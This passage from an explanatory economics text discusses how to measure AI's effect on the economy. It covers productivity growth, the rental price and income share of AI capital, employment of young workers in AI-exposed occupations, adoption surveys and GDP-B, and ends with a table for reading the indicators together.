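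Because the range is centred on 2010, an old trend can count as strong evidence simply by continuing. Suppose capital's share of income has risen 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level. If the series normally strays only two points from its trend, it gets a strong reading even though the trend hasn't changed. The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent rise as evidence. But both strong indicators are continuing long upward trends, so they are weak evidence that AI has changed anything recently.

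Six of the 12 series fall in the mild or strong groups. If all 12 were still fluctuating around their 2010 levels, about 2.4 would fall there by chance. But several indicators overlap, such as the three that involve software or information equipment, so the six are not independent pieces of evidence.

### Productivity growth

Fortune (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's estimate that US labour productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average annual growth of 1.4% over the past decade. Output kept growing that year, while revised figures showed that employers added only 181,000 jobs. Brynjolfsson takes this as a sign that firms are starting to benefit from their earlier spending on AI. But his lab's own tracker rates labour productivity as neutral, and 2.7% is close to the average growth rate for 1995–2004.

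Labour productivity can also rise because firms buy more equipment, so an analyst should read it beside total factor productivity (TFP). The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that the two measures have recently diverged, as they did in the 1990s before the gains from computers became clear, and gives a cautiously optimistic view of growth. TFP also rises in a boom, when people and machines are used more intensively. The quarterly series in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* corrects for this, and uses relative prices to separate productivity in making equipment from productivity in making consumer goods.

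Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to recent productivity gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board judge that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find that software and software R&D contributed half of the 2% annual growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most software is not AI and much of that period came before ChatGPT.

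Carollo and colleagues also found that the prices of direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips, have risen. This may help explain why consumer prices for computers rose in the year to July 2026. AI investment can therefore temporarily lower the cheapening share, even while AI itself gets cheaper.

### The income and rental price of AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues, whose index of AI's rental price came up earlier, propose reading that price together with the share of income that goes to AI capital. The rental price is what a firm pays, or in effect charges itself, to use a piece of capital for a year:

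rental price = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + expected rate of price decline)

Suppose AI capital costs $1,000, investors want a 5% return, 20% of it wears out each year and its price falls 30% a year. The owner must charge 55% of the price, or $550. A year later the same capital costs $700 and rents for $385, so the rent has also fallen 30%. (The April 2026 draft of the paper prints the last term with a minus sign, which doesn't follow from the paper's own definitions.)

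The income share shows how firms respond to the lower price:

change in ln(AI capital income / labour income) = (σ − 1) × change in ln(wage / rental price)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour. If the rental price falls 30% relative to wages, AI capital's income relative to labour's falls 16% when σ is 0.5 and rises 20% when σ is 1.5. A falling rental price with a rising income share therefore suggests AI is replacing workers on a large scale.

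#### Three sources of error

When firms rent AI through the cloud, the accounts record the income under the cloud company, so AI seems confined to the firms that produce it, even though the economy-wide total is about right. For example, if an insurer pays $100 in wages, earns $10 from AI software it owns and rents $15 of AI through the cloud, its AI capital appears to earn 10% as much as its workers. Including the rented AI would raise the figure to 25%.

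Bontadini and colleagues built a trial price index that accounts for gains in capability, using 19 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. Token prices fell 24.5% a year, while prices adjusted for capability fell 38.5% a year, with a 95% interval from 14% to 56%. The adjustment divides the price by a benchmark score whose zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't necessarily 15% more useful than one that scores 130.

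National figures may mainly describe the few companies that invest most in leading models. Bontadini and colleagues separated US software producers from other businesses and found that most of the rise in digital capital's share of income had occurred among the producers. Adding cloud payments back appreciably raised digital capital's share in other businesses, but those payments cover ordinary computing as well as AI.

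#### The same trap as the cheapening share

The income share can fall as a technology spreads, just as the cheapening share can. Bontadini and colleagues estimated elasticities for nine industries in 12 countries, with data from 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. The elasticities were below 1 for every pair of inputs. They then simulated a 10% annual fall in the price of computers, software and communications equipment. In the simulation, the income share of that equipment reached zero within 30 years, and labour's share rose.

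The tracker treats a rising capital share as a sign of transformation, but on these estimates cheaper capital should lower that share. AI could change the pattern by letting firms reorganise production around it, and Bontadini and colleagues accept that their data, which predate generative AI, can't rule this out. Until better estimates exist, a rising capital share is more convincing evidence of transformation if capital is also getting cheaper and profit margins are steady. Otherwise the rise may come from firms gaining more power to raise their prices.

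### Jobs and adoption

Employment can change before prices do, since a firm can stop hiring and keep the savings. Stanford researchers track employment with payroll records from 25,000 US firms. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the gap is much smaller, with employment growing 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

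The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. The researchers found no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. The sample doesn't represent the whole labour market. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also cites a study that attributes a similar drop in junior hiring to remote work.

Surveys of AI use help show whether AI caused a fall in prices, because AI can't have lowered prices much in an industry that hardly uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

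### What people would accept to give up a good

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) counts the value that people get beyond what they pay. To value free and new goods, researchers offer each participant a choice between keeping a service for a month and giving it up for money. They vary the sum from person to person, and they enforce some of the choices so that people have a reason to answer honestly. If half the participants who are offered $40 take it, the median value of the service is $40 a month.

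Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and co-authors, who developed GDP-B, estimated in 2019 that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. If the family that does its taxes with a free chatbot would want $150 to give it up, GDP-B includes that $150, while GDP and the cheapening share leave it out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to use GDP-B for Nordhaus's test for productivity growth that the national accounts miss.

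The main weakness of GDP-B is that its estimates depend on how researchers ask people to value a good. People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The values of similar goods also can't be added together. Someone who uses two similar chatbots might accept $5 to give up either one, because they would still have the other, but want $300 to give up both. GDP-B also covers only what consumers gain directly, so it misses AI that firms use in production.

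### Reading the measures together

In mid-2026, US data most closely matched the second row of the table below, with a low cheapening share and a high, still rising capital share of income. But capital's share began rising long before generative AI, so the rise is weak evidence that firms are keeping savings from AI.

| Cheapening share | Other readings | Likely explanations | What to check next |
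|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Productivity growth flat | Cheap imports, shrinking margins or subsidised prices; or real gains in goods too small to move the total | Import prices, sellers' margins, the accumulated contribution to growth |
| Flat | Capital's share of income rising | Firms are keeping their savings, or machines are multiplying without getting cheaper | Labour cost per unit, profit margins, capital's share of supply chains |
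| Rising | Productivity growth and AI use rising in the same industries | AI is lowering production costs | Whether quality has held up, and whether the gains last for three years |
| Flat | Productivity growth rising | Many goods are improving too slowly to pass the cutoff, or workers have more equipment | The share at a 3% cutoff; TFP beside labour productivity |
| Falling | Base-year share steady, productivity growth slowing | Goods are still getting cheaper, but buyers are spending the savings on slow-improving sectors | The elasticity of substitution |
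| Flat | AI's rental price falling, its income share outside the software industry flat | AI is cheap but hasn't spread, firms use it without replacing many workers, or the accounts miss cloud services | Surveys of AI use, cloud spending by industry |
| Flat | GDP-B rising faster than GDP | Consumers are gaining from free services | Use of free AI services, and falling sales of what they replace |
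| Flat | Everything else flat | AI has had little effect so far, or the price indexes and the accounts share the same errors | The share of spending with no reliable price index |
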